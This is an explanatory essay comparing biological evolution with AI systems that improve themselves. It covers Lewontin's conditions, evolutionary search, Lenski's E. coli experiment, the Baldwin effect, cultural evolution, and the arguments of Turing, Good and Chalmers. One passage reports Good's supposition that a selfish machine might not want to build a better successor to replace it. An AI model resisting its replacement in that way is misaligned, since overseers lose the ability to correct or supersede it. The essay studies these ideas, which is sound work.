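# Biological evolution as a model for machines that design themselves

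## What evolution is, and what it means for a machine to design itself

Biological evolution is change in the inherited traits of a population from one generation to the next. Much of it happens through natural selection, in which some variants leave more offspring than others and pass on their traits. No one chooses which variants succeed. Over billions of years, this unplanned process produced bacteria, trees and eventually human minds.

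Engineers have run imitations of evolution on computers for decades. A program varies candidate designs, scores them, and builds new designs from the ones it keeps. More recently, some AI systems have begun to edit parts of their own code. Whether biology is a good guide to such machines depends on where the two processes match. The answer affects whether people should expect this kind of search to produce systems that go beyond what their designers intended. To answer either question, we need a definition of evolution that does not assume living things.

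### Three conditions, none of them about life

The usual starting point is a short list by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's scheme down to three principles:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differences in reproduction: different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations.

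The population will change as long as all three conditions hold. None of them requires DNA, genes or cells. Lewontin stressed that a population would evolve whether the correlation between parent and offspring came from Mendelian genes or from culture. Selection doesn't require scarcity either, although Darwin came to the idea through Malthus's essay on overpopulation. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

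Lewontin's best example of selection without life was a test-tube experiment by the biochemist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues. They mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme occasionally makes mistakes, and some of the resulting mutants copy faster than the original and take over the mixture. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. If the two started in equal numbers and the ingredients lasted an hour, the mutant would outnumber the original by about 40,000 to one. Without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minutes, so the mutant had no advantage.

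The conditions can also hold at two levels at once, with opposite results. Lewontin reported that in the mould *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle in the cell fluid out-multiplies the normal kind inside each cell, while moulds that carry only the mutant die. He also warned that biologists had written a great deal of theory about selection on molecules, populations and species, with almost no direct evidence that it happened in nature. The same caution applies when someone extends the scheme to a new domain, because a general definition doesn't show how often the process occurs.

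The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, pointed out that the 1970 version is too strict, because it requires fitness itself to be heritable. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable. The next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects reproduction. Lewontin's later version requires only that the variation be partly heritable and that variants leave different numbers of offspring. It handles this case but fails in another. Imagine two types that both reproduce by splitting in two, type A after one day and type B after two. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, yet the A population doubles daily while the B population grows by a factor of √2, about 1.41. A takes over because it reproduces faster, a difference that counting each individual's offspring doesn't capture.

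Some of Godfrey-Smith's other points matter more for machines. Evolution can work with variation that is biased toward useful changes rather than random, though selection then explains less of the result. Copying can be inexact, as long as offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble random members of the parents' generation. The conditions also cover selective breeding, in which a person decides which variants to copy, because they do not distinguish natural from artificial selection.

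All this makes the conditions easy to satisfy on a computer, but it also means that satisfying them guarantees little. The RNA in Spiegelman's tube met all three, and it became better at being copied there.

### The loop of evolutionary search

Evolutionary search is the deliberate version. Suppose an engineer wants a good wing and can describe any wing by a list of twenty numbers (lengths, angles, thicknesses). The procedure then goes roughly like this:

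1. The program creates a population, say 100 lists of random numbers.
2. It scores every list with a rule called the fitness function. Here that might be lift divided by drag in a flight simulator.
3. It selects parents, giving high scorers more chances to reproduce. Many versions leave some room for luck, so that a few weaker candidates stay in the pool.
4. It recombines pairs of parents, for example by taking the first eight numbers from one and the last twelve from the other.
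5. It mutates the offspring by nudging a few numbers at random.
6. It puts the offspring in place of some or all of the old population and goes back to scoring, until the scores stop rising or the time runs out.

This procedure meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. The random start and the mutations supply variation, copying from parents supplies heredity, and the selection step makes some lists reproduce more than others. The scoring has no counterpart in nature, where some beetles leave more offspring than others and "fitter" means only that. In evolutionary search, somebody has to write the fitness function, and the search will then increase whatever that function measures.

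### The weasel

The best-known toy example comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins's book *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). The target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters counting the spaces. Each position can hold any of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27²⁸ possible strings, and a monkey hitting keys at random has about a 1 in 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ chance of typing the line on each attempt. *Reflections on Dawkins' The Blind Watchmaker* repeats Dawkins's estimate that his own computer, generating strings at random, would take about 10³⁰ years to produce it.

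Dawkins then changed the procedure. The program starts with a random string, makes many copies of it with occasional errors, picks the copy that most resembles the target, however slightly, and breeds the next batch from it. One run reached the target in 43 generations and another in 64. The first took about half an hour in a slow programming language.

The gap is so large because, in pure guessing, a string with 27 of its 28 characters right doesn't count as progress. All 28 have to come right together, so their odds multiply. Cumulative selection keeps partial successes, so the numbers of guesses needed for each character add instead. If you guess one position at a time and keep each character once it is correct, each takes 27 guesses on average, and the whole line takes 28 × 27 = 756. The High Altitude Observatory's *The power of Natural Selection* uses a shorter sentence of 23 characters,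 which cuts the number of possible strings by a factor of 14 million but reduces the one-at-a-time total only from 756 guesses to 621.

The program as Dawkins described it is a bit less efficient than that, because it does not lock correct letters in place, so a copy can lose ones its parent had. Suppose each generation has 100 copies and each character has a 5 per cent chance of being redrawn at random. When only one letter is still wrong, a copy must fix it (probability 0.05/27) and keep the other 27 (probability about 0.26). Across 100 copies, the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 5 per cent per generation. The last letter alone therefore takes about twenty generations on average, whereas the early ones came almost one per generation. Even so, the search finishes after testing thousands of strings out of 10⁴⁰.

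Critics have objected that the program proves nothing about nature because an intelligent programmer supplied the answer at the start. TalkOrigins' *Claim CF011.1* replies that Dawkins meant it to demonstrate selection, specifically the difference between cumulative and single-step selection, not to model evolution as a whole. That seems right, but the objection identifies a real limit, and Dawkins himself called the model misleading on this point. The program rewards a string for resembling a target that does not exist yet. In nature, whatever a half-formed trait may later become, it spreads only if it helps with survival or reproduction now, or by chance, or along with something else that helps. The weasel problem is also unusually easy. Each letter contributes to the score independently of the others, so until the string matches the target, there is always a single-letter change that improves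 the score.

A middle case between the weasel program and nature is more typical of engineering. In a later book, Dawkins described programs that evolve simulated spider webs and score each web by how many flies it catches. The programmer chooses the measure of success but doesn't specify what the web should look like, so the program may produce a form the programmer never thought of.

### Gradient descent and language models

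Most of today's AI is made by a different procedure, called gradient descent. It trains a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Gradient descent calculates how the network's error would change if each parameter moved slightly, moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. With a single parameter *w* and an error of (*w* − 3)², starting from *w* = 0, the slope is −6. A downhill step of one tenth of the slope moves *w* to 0.6, the next moves it to 1.08, and further steps bring it closer to 3. Real networks do this with billions of parameters at once. Gradient descent computes which way to go, whereas evolutionary search has to try a change and see how it scores. Gradient descent also adjusts a single network, with no population or reproduction, so Lewontin's conditions do not strictly apply to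 it. Any comparison between it and evolution has to rest on the fact that in both, a blind procedure with a criterion gradually shapes a complicated thing.

A language model is a neural network that developers train, by gradient descent, to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Further training rewards it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a traditional pattern in which developers train a model, freeze it and run it unchanged, and a growing body of work that lets models update themselves or use extra computation while in use. To get a language model to carry out tasks, developers surround it with ordinary software, and the combination is called an agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents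 an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the "scaffold" around it: its instructions, its memory, the tools it can call and the logic that determines what runs when.

### Three degrees of self-design

"A machine that designs itself" can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse. An imaginary agent that repairs software can illustrate them. Its scaffold includes a page of advice on finding bugs.

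At the first degree, a fixed loop improves a product. Engineers write a script that produces variations of the advice page, tests each on a hundred known bugs and keeps the best. The agent gets better but does none of the improving. The weasel program and ordinary training by gradient descent belong here. Ren and colleagues also put the early learning machines here, including Arthur Samuel's draughts program of 1959. Feedback changed how those machines behaved but not the rule by which they learned from it.

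At the second degree, an agent edits itself. After a failed repair, for example, the repair agent rewrites its own advice page and uses the new version for the next repair. Ren and colleagues count only changes that last after the task ends. The agent can change its parameters as well as its scaffold, for instance by training on its own attempts at a task. In either case, they write the step as an update rule *U* that takes the agent's past configurations and any signal its own work has produced, and returns the next configuration. Suppose the repair agent's *U* is a standing instruction to read the log after each failure and revise one paragraph of the page. The agent follows this instruction but cannot change it.

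At the third degree, the agent also edits the procedure that makes the edits. For example, it may decide that its standing instruction to revise one paragraph at a time is too cautious, and rewrite it. Ren and colleagues write that "the improver evolves together with the system it improves". People usually have this arrangement in mind when they talk about runaway self-improvement, because a better editor may make a still better editor. It may also make a worse one, and we can't tell from the definition which to expect.

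In practice, a system may redesign only part of itself. An agent can rewrite every line of its scaffold while the language model that does the rewriting stays frozen, and people outside the system may still control the test used to decide which edits to keep. So when a system's makers describe it as self-improving, it helps to ask which parts stay fixed.

### Where the comparison came from

The comparison is about as old as the field. Turing (1950) came to it by estimating the labour needed to program a machine to play the imitation game, his test of machine thought by typed conversation. He guessed that the machine would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play well. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate could write the program in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He concluded that "some more expeditious method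 seems desirable".

His proposal was to build a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. Since nobody would find a good child machine at the first attempt, the experimenter would have to try one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing saw that this resembles evolution and matched the parts. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the machine correspond to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment takes the place of natural selection. (Strictly, then, his scheme is selective breeding.)

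Turing hoped this process would be faster than evolution, for two reasons. Survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages", and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed up the measuring. The experimenter is also not restricted to random mutations, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. Turing had no measurements to support either reason. The second is also slightly at odds with his remark, a few pages later, that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". If so, tracing the cause of a weakness may be the hard part. Turing did allow that the teacher might still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent, which may be enough for trial and error with good guesses.

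Turing also thought randomness was useful in searching for solutions. To find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, one can try the numbers in order or pick them at random until one works (81 does). Searching in order can mean first going through a huge stretch with no solutions, and Turing thought random search was likely to work better where many solutions exist. He noted that evolution has to search at random, because there is no way to keep track of which genetic combinations have already been tried.

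Turing raised a puzzle that applies directly to an agent that edits its own editing procedure. If a machine's rules completely describe how it will react, whatever happens to it, how can the rules change? He answered that learning changes only less ambitious rules that hold temporarily, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States. Even a program that can rewrite every line of itself runs on a processor or an interpreter that determines what those lines do.

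The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, took the idea further by making the machine the designer. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) called a baby "a product of billions of years of evolution", only about a million of them in human form. He inferred that most of the difficulty lies in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that a baby, and then a baby Newton, would follow at greater expense. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed 1978 as the date. His inference about the lizard assumes that years of evolution measure difficulty for an engineer, which is far from obvious.

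The version that people still cite came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and all later ones to be made by ultraintelligent machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. That last step is the weak one, because the ability to design a better machine doesn't determine how much better it will be or how long each round of design will take.

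Good's argument doesn't need a population, mutations or selection. It replaces the blind loop with a designer that understands what it is designing, so it relies much less on the analogy with evolution than Turing's proposal does. In the 1962 essay, Good also remarked that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one to take its place, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. This problem has no real parallel in Turing's scheme, where the experimenter replaces the machines. Good's famous line that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make included a condition, "provided that the machine is docile enough". Many quotations drop this clause, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

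## How evolution got from simple organisms to human minds

Good counted billions of years of evolution behind a baby, and for most of that time every living thing was a single cell. The dates below are rough, and specialists still argue about the oldest ones, which are based on scarce fossils and on comparisons between the genes of living species. The dates for vertebrates, placental mammals and modern humans come from *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019), a neuroscientist's essay on what designers of neural networks can learn from animal brains.

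| Event | Roughly how long ago | Share of life's history already over |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | at least 3.5 billion years | 0% |
| Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | 1.7 billion years | 51% |
| Nerve cells | 600 million years | 83% |
| Vertebrates | 500 million years | 86% |
| Placental mammals | 100 million years | 97% |
| Hominins (our line after it split from the chimpanzees') | 6 to 7 million years | 99.8% |
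| *Homo sapiens* | a few hundred thousand years | 99.99% |

The early placental mammals already had the basic layout of the neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain from which much of human intelligence seems to derive. Zador adds that there is no evidence that human brains use any fundamentally new principle that mouse brains lack. He takes the late arrival of *Homo sapiens* as a hint that language and reason may be fairly easy to get once the older foundation is in place. He may be right, but his inference assumes, like Good's remark about the lizard, that the time a step took shows how hard it was. That time also depends on population sizes, what the environment happened to favor, and luck.

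### Changes in what evolves

Some steps on this path changed the kind of thing that reproduces. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called these steps the major transitions in evolution. *Early evolution without a tree of life* gives their original list:

1. from replicating molecules to molecules enclosed in compartments
2. from independent replicators to chromosomes
3. from RNA to DNA and protein
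4. from prokaryotes (simple cells such as bacteria) to eukaryotes
5. from asexual to sexual populations
6. from single cells to multicellular organisms
7. from individuals to colonies
8. from primate societies to human societies

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry defined a transition mainly as a change in how living things store and transmit information. In most of their cases, units that could once replicate on their own can afterwards do so only as parts of a larger whole. The eukaryotic cell is the standard example. It most likely began when a bacterium started living inside a different kind of microbe. The descendants of these two organisms can no longer live independently.

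Selection among the parts of a whole can destroy the whole, as it did when fast-multiplying particles killed the mould in Lewontin's paper. A transition therefore lasts only where something limits competition among the parts. Most animals grow from a single fertilised egg, so their cells are close genetic copies, and only eggs and sperm contribute to the next generation. A liver cell that out-multiplies its neighbours produces a tumour but passes nothing to the animal's offspring. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* follows the biologist David Queller in calling a union of relatives like this "fraternal" and a union of unrelated partners, like the eukaryotic cell, "egalitarian". Kinship can't hold an egalitarian union together, but it helps if the partners pass to the next generation together, because then neither can spread without the other.

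Brains don't appear on the list, but they depend on the sixth entry, multicellular organisms. A nerve cell is a specialist that usually never divides again, so it can exist only inside an organism that reproduces on its behalf. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* points out that mundane pressures, such as efficiency and stability, can drive a transition, so cells need not have banded together because brains would one day be useful. Chromosomes, for example, may have spread because linked genes are copied at the same time and compete less. They also allowed organisms to build gene networks too elaborate for loose replicators, but that benefit came later.

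So evolution has changed its own workings, somewhat like an agent at the third degree of self-design. In *Evolutionary Connectionism*, Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) ask whether such changes should tend to make later adaptation easier. They report that the conventional answer is no, because selection cannot prepare for an environment that the population has not yet met, or design a unit for a level of selection that does not yet exist. A person who redesigns a search procedure, by contrast, can at least try to look ahead. Watson and colleagues think that mathematical models of learning may show how evolution can make later adaptation easier without foresight, but they present this as a research programme.

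The last entry on the list, human societies with language, fits badly because humans still reproduce as individuals. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* cites this case in explaining why critics found that the original list lacked theoretical unity. Szathmáry's revised list of seven transitions still ends with the same entry, according to *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*. Whether society is becoming a new level of individual is an open and controversial question, according to *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023), which Szathmáry co-wrote.

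### Brains are expensive

Intelligence is only one of evolution's outcomes, though a timeline that ends with humans makes it look like the goal. The lineage that led to oak trees began with the same first cells and never evolved nerve cells. Bacteria, fungi and plants have always lived without brains, and most animals survive with very small ones. The larva of a sea squirt has a simple brain and breaks down most of it after attaching permanently to a rock.

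Large brains are rare partly because they use so much energy. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest. A larger brain will spread only if it leads to more surviving offspring than using the same energy for muscle, fat or eggs, and for most ways of life it apparently doesn't. Still, a few lineages distantly related to ours, including octopuses and crows, independently evolved considerable intelligence.

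Learning also takes time. Zador imagines one species that performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth and another that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month of learning to catch up. If their adult levels are equal, the species with more inborn skill outcompetes the other, because more of its young survive the first month and it breeds sooner. The learners do better only if they eventually reach a higher level, as they may where conditions change within a lifetime. For example, a fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

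### Rerunning evolution in twelve flasks

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought the path to humans depended a great deal on luck. He argued that if life's history started again from some distant point, the living world would turn out very different. Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, replied that evolution can take many paths but leads to few outcomes, and pointed to separate lineages that had evolved the same adaptations.

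In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began a small-scale evolution experiment that, unlike the history of the vertebrates, can be rerun. He founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Each day his laboratory moves one hundredth of every culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold (about 6.6 doublings) on a little glucose. Every 500 generations it freezes a sample. The frozen bacteria remain alive, so researchers can thaw an ancestor and let it evolve again.

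The medium also contains citrate, left over from an old recipe, with about twelve citrate molecules for every molecule of glucose. *E. coli* can digest citrate inside the cell but can't bring it in from outside when oxygen is present, so every flask held a large supply of food that none of the bacteria could use.

The twelve populations changed in mostly similar ways. They all evolved larger cells and faster growth on glucose, and at least three genes mutated in all twelve. For more than 30,000 generations none of them used the citrate, although each had produced billions of mutations, enough for typical single-letter changes to its DNA to have occurred many times. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports that a citrate-using variant had evolved in one population by generation 31,500.

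The laboratory almost missed the evolution of citrate use. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) recounts that one flask turned unusually cloudy in January 2003. Every earlier case had been contamination, so the staff discarded the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. About three weeks later, the restarted culture turned cloudy too. The frozen samples showed that citrate users made up about 0.5 per cent of the population at generation 31,500 and 19 per cent at generation 32,500, then fell to about 1 per cent before taking over. The first ones were very poor at using citrate, and cells with a better mutation for using glucose probably outcompeted them.

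Blount and colleagues considered two explanations for the long wait. The trait might need one extremely rare mutation, with the same small chance of occurring at any time. Alternatively, one or more earlier mutations might have had to come first. If so, bacteria thawed from later samples should evolve the trait more often than bacteria thawed from early ones. They ran the test three ways:

| Replay | Attempts | Citrate users evolved | Earliest successful starting point | p-value |
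|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily transfers for about 3,700 generations | 72 populations | 4 | generation 30,500 | 0.0085 |
| Plates with citrate as food, kept 59 days | 340 plates | 5 | generation 32,000 | 0.0007 |
| The same on a larger scale, kept 45 days | 2,800 cultures | 8 | generation 20,000 | 0.08 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing successes from generations this late or later if the starting generation made no difference. It is below 0.0001 for the three experiments combined, so a rare mutation alone is unlikely to explain the results. However, the evidence comes from only seventeen successes, and the largest experiment is the weakest statistically. None of 8.4 trillion ancestral cells produced a citrate user, which puts the ancestor's rate at no more than 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation. Later clones that could evolve the trait did so at about 6.6 × 10⁻¹³, nearly twice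 that upper limit, so the true gap is probably larger, but its size can't be determined from this experiment.

*E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally inactive when oxygen is present. Later sequencing showed that a copying error had duplicated a stretch of DNA and put a copy of the gene next to a switch that works in oxygen. Extra copies of this new arrangement then strengthened the bacteria's weak ability to use citrate.

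Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, disputed how rare the evolution of citrate use was. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some in as few as 12 generations, and six came from the strain that founded Lenski's populations. The mutations they sequenced belonged to the same class as those in Lenski's experiment. They concluded that the long wait in his experiment was an artefact of its conditions.

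The main difference was how often the bacteria got fresh food. In most of their experiments, a little glucose or glycerol supported about six generations of growth, and the flask then sat until the end of the week. For days, only cells that could use citrate had anything to grow on. Lenski moved his bacteria to fresh glucose every day. Blount found that the earliest citrate users hardly grew for many hours after the glucose ran out, so under daily transfers they would have gained almost nothing from their new ability.

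The critics are right that the trait's rarity depended on the conditions. But that doesn't explain away the replay results, because the conditions stayed the same within each experiment and only the starting bacteria differed. Blount also gave trillions of ancestral cells weeks on plates with citrate as their food, and none came to live on it. The critics' mutants from Lenski's founding strain all appeared after 63 days, or roughly nine weekly rounds of growth on other food, which may have been enough for a helpful mutation to arise and spread first.

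In *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, a news report for *The Scientist*, Taylor judged the dispute over the citrate-using *E. coli* to be more about semantics than science. Much of it does concern whether the mutant counts as a new species or as new genetic information. It remains unclear why the trait took so long to evolve and appeared in only one population, as Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*. The critics Minnich and Hovde (2025) noted in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that no further citrate users had arisen in Lenski's experiment.

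Both Gould and Conway Morris could cite these results. Changes that were beneficial at each step happened in all twelve flasks, while a change that needed some preparation happened in only one. Nobody knows how many steps towards a human mind were of the second kind, and bacteria in a constant environment are poor evidence on that. A more practical lesson from the dispute about the schedule is that an evolutionary search can miss a useful ability for tens of thousands of generations because the test ends too early to reward the ability's first, weak version.

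### A genome too small for a brain

Evolution led to humans, whose genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. In Zador's calculation, the genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each letter is one of four, and so carries two bits, which gives the whole genome about 6 × 10⁹ bits, somewhat under a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ in total. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so a complete wiring diagram would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. (Zador says at least six orders of magnitude, slightly more than his own figures give.) Even if the number of connections were overestimated a thousandfold, the diagram wouldn't fit.

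In a small enough animal, the brain's wiring diagram would fit in the genome. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so at roughly 8 bits per connection its wiring diagram takes up about 7 kilobytes. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

In a large brain, then, the genome must supply rules for growing the connections. A short rule, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", can produce an enormous network without any learning. Zador thinks most animal behaviour is inborn rather than learned. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and young mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig their own species' burrows.

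Humans are the outlier, with perhaps the longest period of immaturity of any animal. Natural selection did produce learners in our case, but even human learning builds on a good deal of inborn structure. Babies, for instance, can tell faces apart soon after birth, and then learn which faces belong to whom.

This changes what we should compare neural network training with. Zador describes animals as the result of two nested loops. Evolution is the outer loop and works over generations, and learning is the inner one and works within a life. Training an artificial network from scratch has to do what both loops do, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning". On this view, it is unfair to compare the enormous number of examples a network needs with the few a child needs, because the child also inherits what selection extracted from its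 ancestors' lives. Training isn't exactly like evolution and learning combined, though, since everything a child inherits has to pass through a gigabyte of DNA. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, which tested the idea on artificial networks, suggests that this limit favours simple circuit patterns that can be reused.

### How learning can guide selection

The two loops can also affect each other. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) used a small simulation to show why learning can affect evolution even though a parent's genes don't record what it has learned.

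Their imaginary organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, each controlled by one gene. A gene can be 1 (the connection is present), 0 (it is absent) or ? (a switch that the organism sets for itself). Only one arrangement of the connections is useful. All the others are equally worthless, including those with 19 of the 20 connections right.

Without the question marks, evolution has to search 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities, with none of the partial credit that guided the weasel program. Sexual reproduction makes the search harder, because an organism that finds the right arrangement will probably mate with one that lacks it, and mixing their genes will break the arrangement up. Hinton and Nowlan's simulation without learning never solved the problem.

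Now suppose that an organism has 10 genes set correctly and 10 question marks. During its life it tries random switch settings and stops if it finds the good network. Each try has a 1 in 2¹⁰ (1 in 1,024) chance, so it has about a 62 per cent chance of succeeding within 1,000 tries. An organism with 15 correct genes and 5 question marks has a 1 in 32 chance per try and usually finds the network early in life. One with a single wrong gene can never find it. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) makes the point that learning gives value to a partly correct set of genes that would otherwise be useless. The more complete the set, the sooner the organism tends to find the good network. Selection can therefore move towards that network gradually, and in the simulation it reached it with far fewer than a million organisms.

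Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. In its full form, a behaviour that animals once had to learn becomes inborn over generations. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, object that Hinton and Nowlan's simulation showed selection for the ability to learn, not the full effect. The simulation's results partly support this objection. Once only a few question marks remained, a handful of tries was almost always enough to set them, so there was little pressure to replace them with fixed genes.

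Hinton and Nowlan acknowledged other limits. They chose an extreme problem to keep the arithmetic clear. Learning helps in this way only where evolution would otherwise have no gradual improvements to select, and nobody knows how often that happens in nature. The organism must also recognise the good network when it finds it, so some ability to judge success has to evolve first.

### Culture as a second inheritance

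People pass on some of what they learn, unlike Hinton and Nowlan's organisms, which pass on none of it. Other animals also copy one another, but human groups add to what they copy, so later generations inherit skills that no individual could have worked out alone. This process, called cumulative culture, can meet Lewontin's conditions, which don't require genes.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that this kind of culture explains our species' success more than individual cleverness does. One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide compounds. Amazonian peoples make it safe through a long process of grating, rinsing and waiting. Because the poison can take years to do visible harm, a cook who skipped a step would see nothing wrong. People can benefit from following such a recipe exactly, even if they don't know why it works.

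In a 2004 paper Henrich gave the idea a mathematical form. Suppose that *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person in their group. A typical copy falls short of the model by an amount α, but copies vary with a spread β, and now and then a learner does better than the model. The group's average skill then changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill accumulates only if this is positive, which requires *N* to be larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). The group needs about 620 learners if the typical loss is seven times the spread, and about 1,700 if the skill is harder to copy and the loss is eight times the spread. In a group smaller than the threshold, the skill decays even though nobody has become less intelligent. Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than ten thousand years ago. People there later had a much simpler set of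 tools than their mainland neighbours.

Critics have attacked both the example and the model. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' tools suited the conditions they lived in. In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues found only weak evidence that population size drives the complexity of tools, and questioned whether people learn by copying the best performer. The psychologist Steven Pinker gives more weight than Henrich does to individual reasoning about causes, which helps people invent things and notice when a recipe has stopped working.

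Culture accounts for nearly all of the change in human ability since the last ice age. Farming is roughly 10,000 years old, or about 400 human generations, and writing is about half that age. Genes have changed a little in that time, but not in any way that could explain engineering or mathematics. Culture alone doesn't explain the difference between humans and chimpanzees, however, because chimpanzees raised in human homes don't grow up to speak. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues found that chimpanzees did about as well as two-year-old children on problems about space, quantity and cause, but much worse at learning from a demonstration. That suggests humans are born with a gift for picking up culture. Critics replied that only the children were learning from their own species. No one can assign separate percentages to genes and culture, because a brain that could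 absorb culture was of little use without any culture to absorb, and the two probably developed together.

Culture is also a slow way to copy what a brain has learned. A child needs years to learn part of what its teachers know, and the rest is lost when they die. Engineers can start a new network with all the connection strengths of a trained one, which neither genes nor culture allows animals to do. Zador contrasts this practice with inheritance through the genome, which can carry only limited information.

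## Does the evolution of minds show that machine minds can be made?

Natural selection produced human minds although nobody planned them, and several writers have inferred that engineers should be able to make minds too. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, compared AI to the early history of flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane. Flying machines were very hard to build without enough power for their weight, but they overtook birds within a few decades of the first successes. Moravec thought AI was similarly held back by a lack of computing power.

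He estimated the shortage from human vision, which by his count applies about 10,000 simple operations a second to whole images of a million pixels. The PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories, took at least 160 seconds for one such operation, making it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec expected electronics to close this roughly millionfold gap within ten years. The AI pioneer John McCarthy, whose initials are on the file, probably wrote an early reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would lead to human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times faster, a thousand times the speedup Moravec had asked for.

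Moravec also had a general reason for optimism. The number of trials needed to find the best arrangement of parts grows exponentially with the number of parts. With 20 parts and ten options for each, there are 10²⁰ combinations to try. But a designer who assembles the parts five at a time, and settles each group before starting the next, has only 4 × 10⁵ to try. The result will probably be clumsier than the best design, but the designer can finish it. Evolution worked in stages like this, from amino acids to proteins, cells and organs, and engineers can too. Moravec concluded that when we find something in nature, designing something equally good can't be impossibly difficult.

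The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in steps:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

He used "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. Defeaters include a nuclear war or a decision not to build such systems. He supported the second step by arguing that evolution had no intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to produce intelligence much faster.

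Chalmers listed several objections to the argument: evolution may have needed a non-mechanical process, a history too complicated to reproduce, or an enormous amount of luck. He suggested adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who believes in extraordinary luck has to reject the first premise. This clarifies where the disagreement is but gives no reason to think that the luck was ordinary, and most of what philosophers have since written about the argument concerns whether it was.

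### Two arguments in one

The most careful treatment is by the researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated two arguments that earlier writers had run together. Both begin with the same two premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution, which means roughly that most planets with life would get there without extraordinary luck.

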